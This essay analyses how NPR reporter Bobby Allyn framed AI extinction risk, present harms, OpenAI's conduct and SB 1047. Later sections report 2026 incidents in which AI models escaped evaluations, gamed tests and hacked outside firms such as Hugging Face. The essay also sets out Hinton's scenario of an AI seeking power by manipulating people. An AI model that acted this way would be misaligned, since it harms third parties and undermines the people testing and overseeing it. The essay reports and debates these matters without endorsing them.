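# How NPR's Bobby Allyn reports AI risk, hype and the power of AI companies

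## The reporter, his reports and the people he quotes

Bobby Allyn is a technology correspondent at NPR, the US public radio network. Between 2022 and 2025 he reported for a general audience on a Google engineer who thought a chatbot had a soul, AI researchers who warned of human extinction, how OpenAI policed itself, and the heavy investment in data centres.

AI is only part of Allyn's beat. NPR's *Bobby Allyn*, the biography on Delaware's public radio station, also lists Big Tech, startups, social media, surveillance and privacy, tech litigation and Silicon Valley culture. It mentions his coverage of TikTok's battle with US regulators, the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Before that, he covered criminal justice at WHYY, the public station in Philadelphia, and helped lead NPR's reporting on Bill Cosby's two criminal trials. He has also been a staff reporter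 at Nashville Public Radio, The Oregonian and The Tennessean. His background in covering courts and companies, rather than in computer science, shows a little in his AI reports, which give more detail about who promised what and who is paying than about how a model works.

An older version of NPR's biography *Bobby Allyn*, carried by the Missouri station KBIA, describes Allyn as a business reporter in San Francisco. By September 2025, the Florida station WUWF had a newer version that describes him as a technology correspondent based in Los Angeles. The change in title matters little, since PBS was already introducing him as a technology correspondent in June 2024.

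Allyn is also one of several people at NPR who cover the subject. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, covered fears of a race to build powerful AI while safety lags. A month later, NPR's programme All Things Considered ran *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough and exciting* (Sánchez, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a segment on the network's AI reporting team. Allyn's emphasis is his own, or his and his editors', rather than NPR's.

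### Framing and the other terms

Media scholars call the choice of emphasis framing. The usual definition comes from Robert Entman's 1993 article *Framing*, in the Journal of Communication. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes it: to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...". This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do about it. *Framing Theory*, an online course text, distinguishes selection, which is what a text includes or leaves out, from salience, which is what it plays up or plays down. Entman's ways of making something more salient include placement, repetition and association with familiar cultural symbols.

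Allyn often refers to popular culture. In May 2023 more than 300 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That day, in *Mitigating the risk of AI should be a global priority, open letter says*, Allyn told the host that he felt as if he were in an episode of "Black Mirror", the television series about technology gone wrong. Three days earlier he had opened *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* with the rapper Snoop Dogg wondering aloud whether he was in a movie. These references make the warnings easier to remember but also associate them with fiction, and the transcripts don't show whether listeners took them more or less seriously as a result.

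Critics complain that scholars have defined "framing" in so many ways that it sometimes covers everything and explains little, according to AURA Lab, a site at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. That seems fair, and the remedy is to use the word narrowly, for a report's choice of what to put first, whom to quote and how to explain their words. Those choices shape what the audience takes the issue to be, and anyone can check them against a transcript. Finding out what the audience then believes would take surveys or experiments.

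Extinction risk is the possibility that AI systems escape human control and end or permanently disempower humanity. Present-day harms are those AI already causes, such as deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), voice-cloning scams, misinformation and harm to vulnerable users. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Self-regulation means that AI companies write and enforce their own safety rules without being legally required to.

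Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the May 2024 broadcast *OpenAI faces new scrutiny on AI safety*, Allyn explained it as making sure superintelligent AIs share human goals, "in short, safety". Safety is broader than alignment, though the shorthand is adequate for radio. For example, a voice-cloning program that does exactly what a scammer asks is aligned with the scammer's goals but unsafe for everyone else.

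### Who is speaking, and in what format

Allyn gives much of his own view of AI in host interviews, a radio format in which a presenter questions the reporter, who summarises and interprets in his own voice, sometimes with a clip or two from other people. When Mary Louise Kelly asked him how seriously people were taking the extinction statement, his answer included his own interpretation, that the extreme language "is really intended to attract attention". A year later, in a television segment by Bennett and Hudgins on the PBS NewsHour, he said of killer robots at war with humanity, "I don't think we're anywhere near that."

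He rarely writes like this in his articles, though they do contain judgements. In *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025), he writes, "There is reason to be skeptical," then immediately cites research findings and an economist, so readers can see the basis for the scepticism. The Hinton report is in a third format, the produced radio piece, which alternates scripted narration with recorded tape. There, the judgement comes mostly between clips, when the reporter tells listeners what the speaker meant.

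Interviews with Allyn need care as evidence of his views, because the host chooses the questions and sets their frame and tone. Kelly compared the extinction warning to the science fiction of her 1980s youth before she asked Allyn about it. Geoff Bennett of PBS read out the words "human extinction" and asked, to laughter, what these people knew that the rest of us didn't. Allyn also uses phrases such as "the cynical take here is" or "many are wondering" to air a view without fully endorsing it, and it would be wrong to treat these as his settled opinion.

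The transcripts are imperfect too. NPR warns that a contractor produces its transcripts on a rush deadline and that the audio is the authoritative record. PBS says that its transcripts, which machines and people generate together, may contain errors. A whole answer is still decent evidence of what Allyn thinks, but a single odd word may be a transcription error.

### The seven reports

Three of the seven reports are written articles, and the other four are broadcasts. The earliest article, NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul*, came out in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT. KPBS's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, about the state bill SB 1047, followed in September 2024. The copy on KPBS, a San Diego station, has NPR's copyright line but no reporter's name in the text, so the attribution to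 Allyn is slightly less certain than for the other six reports. The third article is the one on the AI bubble.

| Report | Date | News event | Format | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 16 June 2022 | A Google engineer claims that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, is sentient | Written article | Engineer Blake Lemoine; critics Gary Marcus, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru; Google |
| Hinton | 27 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google and is warning about AI | Produced radio report | Hinton; an archive clip of Snoop Dogg |
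| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, issues the one-sentence statement | Host interview, radio | Allyn; a clip of Hinton; unnamed "other experts" |
| Safety committee | 29 May 2024 | OpenAI sets up a safety committee after dissolving its alignment team | Host interview, radio | Allyn; clips of computer scientist De Kai |
| PBS interview | 5 June 2024 | Current and former OpenAI employees publish a letter of warning | Host interview, television | Allyn alone |
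| SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill | Written article | Written statements by Governor Gavin Newsom, Senator Scott Wiener, an OpenAI executive, and Hinton with AI company employees |
| AI bubble | 23 November 2025 | Nvidia's chief executive tells investors that he sees no bubble | Written article | An economist, investors, a financial analyst, a White House adviser and company executives |

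These seven are a selection, so they cannot show how often Allyn says something. WNYC's *Bobby Allyn*, the New York station's list of his appearances, has 19 entries between 29 December 2023 and 17 May 2024 alone. Judging by their titles and summaries, five are mainly about AI: lawsuits against AI developers, AI agents that run errands, OpenAI's thinking about erotica, and two on a ChatGPT that talks and sings. Four are about TikTok. The same list includes an October 2023 item on a technology that even Google was afraid to release and a July 2023 item on Hollywood actors who object to studios cloning them with AI.

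The list has no reports between May 2024 and February 2025, so it includes nothing on the safety committee or SB 1047. The seven reports are evidence of what Allyn said, in his exact words, and when he said it. Claiming that he "usually" says something would require a count of everything he has broadcast and written. The latest report dates from November 2025, so the seven can't show how he covers these subjects in 2026.

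### Whom he relies on

In the LaMDA article, three AI researchers and Lemoine's own employer dispute his claim or find the debate a distraction. But Allyn gives Lemoine more space than any of them. He interviewed Lemoine, quotes him at length, and ends with his farewell message to the chatbot. Of the critics, only Marcus, a cognitive scientist, gave NPR an interview. Mitchell's words come from Twitter, and Allyn paraphrases Gebru in a single sentence. Readers may find the article sympathetic to Lemoine because of the space he gets, even though the number of critics makes it look dismissive.

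The Hinton report includes no critic. The only other recorded voice is Snoop Dogg's, included for colour. One could defend this as a profile of a man with a warning, but then the natural place for a reply was the interview on the extinction statement three days later. There, Allyn gives one sentence to "other experts" who say that nobody should be freaking out just yet, without naming them or giving their reasons. The interview also includes two recorded lines from Hinton that had already aired in the earlier report.

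This is an odd result for a reporter who plainly has doubts about the doomsday language. Listeners hear a recording of a famous person who is worried, but they have only Allyn's word for the doubts, which may well have been right. Researchers who think extinction talk is mistaken have real arguments, and none of the seven reports quotes a named AI researcher making them.

Nobody from OpenAI appeared in Allyn's 2024 broadcasts to defend the company. His report on the safety committee had one outside expert, De Kai, who wanted government to set rules for AI companies. Allyn also summarised complaints from former staff and an Economist article by two former board members, and told listeners what OpenAI had announced. A week later, on PBS, he used no clips, but said he had talked that day to one of the employees behind the letter, whom he did not name.

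The SB 1047 article is the most balanced of the seven. Newsom and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argue against the bill, while Wiener argues for it, as do Hinton and the AI company employees in their letter. All the quotations come from written sources (the veto message, posts on X and letters). That is sensible for a news story about a Sunday veto, and it presents each side in its own careful wording. But the two sides don't respond to each other in these prepared statements, and no reporter asks them to go beyond what they wrote.

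Allyn names ten people in the bubble article, more than in any other article discussed here. He quotes several of the optimists from other sources: Jensen Huang of Nvidia from an earnings call, the White House adviser David Sacks from his own podcast, and a JPMorgan executive from CNBC. He credits no outside source for his quotations from the three main doubters, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the analyst Gil Luria, which suggests that he interviewed them. He also returns to these three repeatedly to explain the deals.

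No AI researcher appears in the article. That would hardly matter in a story about debt and chip orders, but Kedrosky also makes a technical claim, that AI had more or less stopped improving, and nobody who builds or tests models confirms or disputes it.

Hinton appears in three of the seven reports, more than any other source. People whom AI has already hurt rarely appear. Allyn repeatedly brings up scams, impersonation and misinformation, but no scam victim or investigator of such cases speaks in any of these reports. The closest example is the actress Scarlett Johansson, whose complaint that OpenAI had copied her voice is summarized in one sentence in the May 2024 broadcast.

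## Extinction warnings and harms already happening

Before ChatGPT existed, Allyn had already reported the complaint that speculation about AI distracts from the damage it does. In NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, from June 2022, he wrote that some experts thought the LaMDA debate had drawn attention from "more tangible issues with the technology". He cited Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had left Google in 2020 after a controversy over her work on the ethics of its AI. In Allyn's paraphrase, she argued that the LaMDA affair drew attention away from the real-world harm AI systems can do.

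Gebru was objecting to talk of sentience rather than extinction, but critics of the extinction warnings made much the same complaint a year later. Allyn doesn't list the harms she meant, though his article touches on one of them, bias. Google had originally asked the engineer, Blake Lemoine, to find out whether LaMDA showed prejudice, for example against certain religions. The article doesn't say what he found and turns instead to whether LaMDA has a soul, which is more or less the shift in attention Gebru was complaining about.

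Still, the sentience story had some bearing on real harm. Margaret Mitchell predicted in the same article that if one person perceived consciousness in a chatbot today, more would tomorrow. People who take a chatbot for a person can get hurt, and Allyn covered allegations of that kind in December 2024 in *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR article that Michigan Public republished. The parents of two young Texans were suing Character.AI, whose chatbots take on personalities and keep users company. They alleged that the company had exposed a girl, who was nine when she first used Character.AI, to "hypersexualized content". They also alleged that a bot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and, after he complained about limits on his screen time, had expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents.

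Allyn consistently presents these as the suit's allegations. He reports the lawyers' statement that nobody had edited the chat logs and the company's reply that it has a separate model for teenagers. The allegations are still far more specific than the "misinformation" he mentions in interviews, because they concern particular children and messages that a court can examine. This article probably makes a better case for covering present-day harms than anything he said on air about extinction.

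### What Hinton was warning about

In the May 2023 radio report, Allyn gave two reasons why Geoffrey Hinton had changed his mind about AI. A Google chatbot had unsettled him by seeming to understand a joke, and he had come to think that machines might outperform people in "maybe only five years", rather than the 30 to 50 he had long expected. Hinton said such systems "could decide to take over" and, in a later clip, that they "might get bad motives and take control".

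Allyn then tells listeners that Hinton "isn't talking about a robot invasion of the White House" but something more like the ability to run sophisticated disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. In the next clip, Hinton says, "This isn't just a science fiction problem," and adds that it is "probably going to arrive fairly soon".

The gloss doesn't fit the surrounding clips, in which Hinton never mentions elections or disinformation. Election disinformation had already arrived by 2023, and nobody then thought of it as science fiction. Three days later, in *Mitigating the risk of AI should be a global priority*, Allyn played the science-fiction line again, straight after Hinton's warning about AI taking control, where it makes obvious sense.

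Hinton had also explained his views at length in a PBS interview with Bennett and Cuevas three weeks before the NPR report. He listed fake news, polarisation, job losses and discrimination, and said that many other people talked about those. "I want to talk about a different risk", he said, meaning superintelligent AI taking control from people.

Hinton described how an AI could gain power over people without anyone building it to be malicious. People might give an AI a goal and let it set subgoals, just as a traveller going to the airport must first find a taxi. The AI would soon notice that getting more power makes almost every other goal easier to reach. Because it would have learned from everything people have written, including Machiavelli, it might know how to manipulate them into handing over power without realising it. That same month, Fortune (2023) reported, Hinton put himself "in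 the camp that thinks this is an existential risk".

Allyn's gloss kept Hinton's point about manipulation but left out the loss of control, which Hinton had gone public to talk about. Manipulation was Hinton's example of how AI might take control. Allyn's line about the White House may be a compressed version of what Hinton told PBS, that a person can invade a building in Washington without going there, just by manipulating people. Hinton may also have discussed elections in parts of the interview that NPR didn't air. The report aired again the next day as *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* (Allyn, 2023), with a different host but the same gloss.

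### "Over-the-top"

Allyn was blunter about the one-sentence extinction statement. He called it "pretty alarmist" and its language "pretty over-the-top", though he said that serious people had signed it. He then said that experts meant different things by the "doom" in P(doom). Some meant AI taking over a power grid, some meant mass job loss, and some thought doom was already happening as AI made the harms of social media worse.

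Allyn is not alone in using the term loosely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, calls "doom" a catch-all and includes attacks that cripple critical infrastructure, so the power grid is a reasonable example. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both sides of the debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

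Including job loss and misinformation stretches the term P(doom) much further. Another NPR reporter, Kaste (2025), used it in its ordinary sense in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, for the chance that a superhuman intelligence "would act quickly to wipe us out". Under Allyn's definition, people's estimates can't be meaningfully compared. Someone who means misinformation should say 100%, since it is already here, while someone who agrees with them about everything but means extinction might say 5%. The host had asked about extinction, but listeners could easily have concluded that many of the worried experts were worried about jobs and social media.

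A year later, on PBS, Allyn used P(doom) more narrowly, for the theoretical possibility that a superintelligent AI might one day turn on humanity. He pictured this as killer robots marching around cities and called it "kind of a theoretical academic exercise at this point". He contrasted it with the everyday "real risks" of deepfakes, impersonation and misinformation. He said that, according to the former employees whose public letter he was there to discuss, OpenAI didn't care enough about these everyday risks.

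Thirteen current or former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter describes a single range of "serious risks", from deeper inequality, through misinformation, to AI systems that escape human control and might wipe out humanity. It doesn't mark the last of these as hypothetical. Allyn's summary may partly reflect his conversation with one of the signatories that day, but a viewer who knew only his answer would have misjudged the letter.

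Most of the letter is about protecting employees who raise concerns, not ranking risks. The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them wasn't yet regulated. Someone who fears only deepfakes or only extinction could support all of these demands, so Allyn didn't need to choose between the risks on the employees' behalf.

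Allyn brings up robots in 2023 and again in 2024 as the thing people shouldn't expect, though neither Hinton in these interviews nor the employees in their letter mention any. Robots are easy to dismiss, but Hinton's scenario doesn't need them, so dismissing them doesn't answer his argument.

### The best case for each emphasis

Allyn might have made a stronger case for his emphasis by quoting critics who spoke out on the day of the extinction statement. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices: data theft, energy use, the spread of biases and the pollution of the information ecosystem. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised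 as raising the alarm". A few weeks earlier, in Fortune (2023), Mitchell had criticized Hinton more personally, saying it was a privilege to jump past discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography, which were already hurting people, and "worry about something farther off".

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives' motives, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms. She adds that the latest warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues that, with research money getting scarcer, more urgent harms should come first. Legislators' time is also limited, even if the public can worry about both kinds of harm at once.

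Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn this into a proper argument and test it. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts because it has four effects:

- it feeds hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
- it helps companies steer discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for the future

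They found little support for any of these. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. California's governor also signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk (they cite Allyn for the veto). They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased training data may do nothing about existential risk.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, isn't neutral, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The California example is also limited evidence, because it shows that politicians still acted on present-day harms but not how much more they might have done if nobody had been talking about extinction.

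The case against Allyn's emphasis is mainly about accuracy. If Hinton means that AI may take control, listeners need to hear that before they can decide whether he is wrong. The two risks also need different remedies. Labelling fake videos might help with disinformation but would do little about a system that its makers can't control. Hinton's proposal to spend about as much on keeping AI under control as on making it more powerful sounds extravagant if the worry is fake news. People can also take extinction seriously without neglecting other harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. When Bennett raised the distraction complaint on PBS, Hinton similarly said that the other harms were very important and that people should work on those too.

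Allyn's instinct has some support as a way to reach an audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and reported that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, while extinction campaigns haven't produced sustained mobilisation. That finding is useful for a campaigner choosing a topic, but it doesn't help a reporter explain what Hinton said.

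### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories distract people from other harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

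Participants in each study were split into four groups. One saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI, another saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between the groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

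The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't reduce ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose slightly, by 0.18, in the first study. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

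In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third study, which was larger. A small effect on perceived impact remains possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

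These results are evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes listeners stop caring about deepfakes. They don't settle Lennard's complaint or the one from Brookings, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws the same distinction and leaves funding, agenda-setting and regulation as open questions. The experiment also lasted only as long as a survey, while Allyn's audience hears about AI for years. Still, it suggests that he could have explained Hinton's warning plainly without making listeners care less about misinformation.

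### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days later Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models during testing. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* explains how the cases differed. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to cheat and blamed a misunderstanding with the outside company that had set up its tests. Only the newest Anthropic model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic said that even this model went further than the company wanted.

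Other NPR journalists covered the story. In NPR's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026), host A Martínez asked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whether humans were still in charge. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said they were, but perhaps not for long. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and in his view they "didn't care". If companies race to make AI smarter before they know how to make it care, he said, "we're headed for a bad ending".

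Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks this is the wrong story. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said that OpenAI had trained the models to attack computer systems, set them an impossible task in an insecure environment and failed to monitor them. She argued that saying the models went "rogue" excuses the company and makes its product sound unstoppable. She also criticized Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who had written that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Khlaaf said that METR hadn't seen the system logs and had speculated from the little information it had.

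Khlaaf and Soares disagree less about the danger than this suggests. She accepts that people could build AI that runs out of control with catastrophic results, as happened with the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl. But she says nobody concluded from Chernobyl that the reactor was superintelligent, and she blames negligent builders. She wants compulsory, independent audits like those in the nuclear industry. Soares thinks the problem lies in the models themselves. He says nobody yet knows how to make them care about their instructions, so more secure test environments wouldn't solve it.

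Some experts objected to calling the models rogue because the models were still pursuing the objective OpenAI had set. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom is not reassured by this, since the AI that destroys the world to make paperclips in the classic thought experiment is also just pursuing its given goal. Hinton's subgoal argument on PBS had the same structure. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype*, is closer to Khlaaf's view and wants incident reporting, independent audits and liability rules rather than a kill switch. But she grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, since they had warned for years about an AI that escapes containment and attacks a third party.

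Both explanations can be true, because a careless company can also have a model that does dangerous things nobody asked for. The break-ins don't fit the division Allyn made on PBS between a "hypothetical risk" and "real risks". The intrusion at Hugging Face was a present-day harm. It was also a small, real case of developers losing control of their systems during a test, which is the first step in the scenario he had called theoretical. Allyn was speaking in June 2024 and qualified his claim with "at this point", and extinction itself is still a forecast.

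By September 2026 the extinction debate had reached a much larger audience. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Allyn had some reason to treat P(doom) estimates warily, since within an AI lab such a figure can simply express enormous uncertainty. But people outside the labs increasingly took it as they would a warning from an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety. On 15 September, NPR's All Things Considered broadcast a segment by Brumfiel (2026), *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, on whether and how AI could wipe out humanity.

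## Company promises, regulation and power

Allyn has been more consistent about AI companies than about the dangers of their products. He repeatedly says that executives ask for rules while continuing to govern themselves. He made this point as early as the day of the extinction statement in May 2023, when Mary Louise Kelly asked him how lawmakers were responding.

Allyn said Washington was interested but slow, while the EU was already debating its AI Act. The act would make companies reveal how much copyrighted material their systems contained and hold them responsible for how people used their AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently urged regulation in Washington, but once the EU got down to specifics, he warned that OpenAI might be unable to comply and might have to leave. Allyn said "the cynical take here" was that the executives were "kind of just looking like good guys"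 when they knew that nothing might actually be done.

Altman had withdrawn the threat by then. He made it on a Wednesday, and by that Friday, 26 May, he had tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Allyn's interview aired the following Tuesday and didn't mention the reversal. The original remark was also milder than listeners might have guessed, since Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply and would stop operating in Europe only if it couldn't, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe*.

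The omission is an error, but correcting it doesn't refute the cynical take. Altman still thought the draft would be "overregulating", and he told Reuters he had heard that the EU was going to pull it back. The episode doesn't reveal his motive, since a person can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular draft. Allyn himself had said minutes earlier that the extinction statement was meant as a wake-up call to policymakers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its signatories expected nothing to happen. A better test is what a company does when a specific bill is close to becoming law at home, as happened to OpenAI in California a year later.

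### The safety committee

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its alignment team and then announced a safety and security committee. Allyn reported that a former executive had said safety was taking a back seat to "shiny products". The executive was Jan Leike, who had just resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time.

Allyn told Kelly that Altman was going to lead the new committee. OpenAI (2024) named its board chairman, Bret Taylor, as the committee's chair and Altman as one of four directors leading it. Allyn therefore overstated Altman's formal role, but the conflict of interest was real. The committee would send its recommendations to the full board, where Altman also sat, and the committee's five other members were OpenAI's own heads of safety, security and research. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off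 of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left the committee by September.

Allyn is less reliable on the committee's purpose. He said it would focus on preventing impersonation, disinformation and "all sorts of other harms". OpenAI's announcement mentions neither impersonation nor disinformation. In it, OpenAI described the committee's remit as "critical safety and security decisions" across its projects, and said it had begun training its next frontier model on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). As with Hinton a year earlier, Allyn replaced a broader concern with familiar harms.

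De Kai, the computer scientist in the broadcast, complained that AI companies lacked clear guidelines and a level playing field. He didn't want "unelected tech executives" making crucial decisions for society. Kelly then asked what this meant for the public with the latest ChatGPT, and Allyn answered that OpenAI "and really all AI companies can do whatever they want".

Taken literally, that was wrong. Copyright law applied to OpenAI, and The New York Times was already suing the company under it. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was keen to use existing laws against bad behaviour in the industry, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 also required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. But Kelly had asked about a product launch,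 and Allyn was nearly right about that. He could have said "Nobody can stop them from releasing it", which is just as short and more accurate, because no US law made OpenAI test a new model for catastrophic risks before releasing it, and no regulator had to approve the release.

### Scarlett Johansson and the publishers

Allyn's best reporting on corporate power is a story he broke nine days before the safety committee broadcast. OpenAI had demonstrated a talking ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, which many people thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Altman posted the film's title on X the same day. In *Scarlett Johansson demands answers about the voice for ChatGPT's personal assistant* (2024), Allyn explains that he wondered what Johansson's representatives thought, so he asked them.

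Johansson said in Allyn's NPR article *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) that Altman had asked to license her voice nine months earlier and she had declined. He tried again two days before the launch. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice, and OpenAI withdrew it. The article also presents OpenAI's side fairly. Altman said the company had cast another actress before contacting Johansson, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told NPR that she had needed to go and listen to Johansson's voice.

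On the radio, Allyn added that the other actress "of course, does sound like Scarlett Johansson". He then had the resemblance tested. At NPR's request, a speech lab at Arizona State University used AI models to score how similar Sky's voice was to those of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of them, NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported. About a dozen actresses were at least as close, and the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. The lab concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reported that another expert found no match.

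No such test can show whether OpenAI chose its actress because she resembled Johansson, and Allyn acknowledges in his article that nobody knew whether Altman had ever suggested this to the people casting the voice. He was less careful in his broadcast on the safety committee, where he said the accusation had hurt OpenAI's image as a trustworthy company but didn't mention the denial or the other actress.

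A week later, on PBS, Bennett and Hudgins had Allyn explain why OpenAI's conduct bothered its own employees. He said the company had started as a nonprofit research lab and was "supposed to be a nonprofit answer to big tech". The employees thought it now behaved just like big tech, chasing profit and market share with products that society wasn't ready for. Their complaint is easier to understand because OpenAI had promised to be different from companies like Meta and Amazon, which nobody had expected to put anything ahead of competition.

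Geoff Bennett then asked about news publishers, some of which were selling OpenAI access to their articles while The New York Times sued. Allyn said OpenAI "has publishers by the scruff of their neck". As he described it, publishers could take the money because they had no choice, or sue over articles OpenAI had already used without consent or payment. He presented both strategies fairly, but he treated the outcome as settled when he said "no matter what, they have this material". Two weeks earlier, he had told NPR listeners that courts had yet to decide how to balance creators' rights against AI companies' use of their work. Publishers might therefore still win damages, which gave them somewhat more leverage than he suggested.

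Allyn counted NPR's articles among those that ChatGPT's answers draw on, so his employer had an interest in the question. By August 2026, NPR also had a financial connection to an AI company. After Ruwitch reported that month, in *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning*, on models that had broken out of their test environments, the host told listeners that "Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR". The funding is not evidence of influence on Allyn, whose reports discussed here date from 2022 to 2025 and are mostly about other companies, and the segment with the disclosure was not flattering to Anthropic.

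### What SB 1047 would have done

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and couldn't have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers.

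"Critical harm" had a narrow meaning. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by an AI acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms counted only if they were similarly severe.

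KPBS's summary, that the bill would have made tech companies "legally liable for harms caused by AI models", is much too broad. The bill wouldn't have covered a faked celebrity voice or a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to hurt himself. Even after a catastrophe, a developer would have been liable under the bill only if it had broken one of the bill's rules, most of which required "reasonable care". The attorney general could then have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, a first penalty would have been at most about $10 million. The article later says that the safety tests were for "massively powerful" models, but a reader could easily take the liability to be general.

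The list of opponents partly supports the cynical view. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing Google and Meta. Altman had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Fifteen months later, his company was fighting a bill that the center's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had co-sponsored, according to a California State Senate press release.

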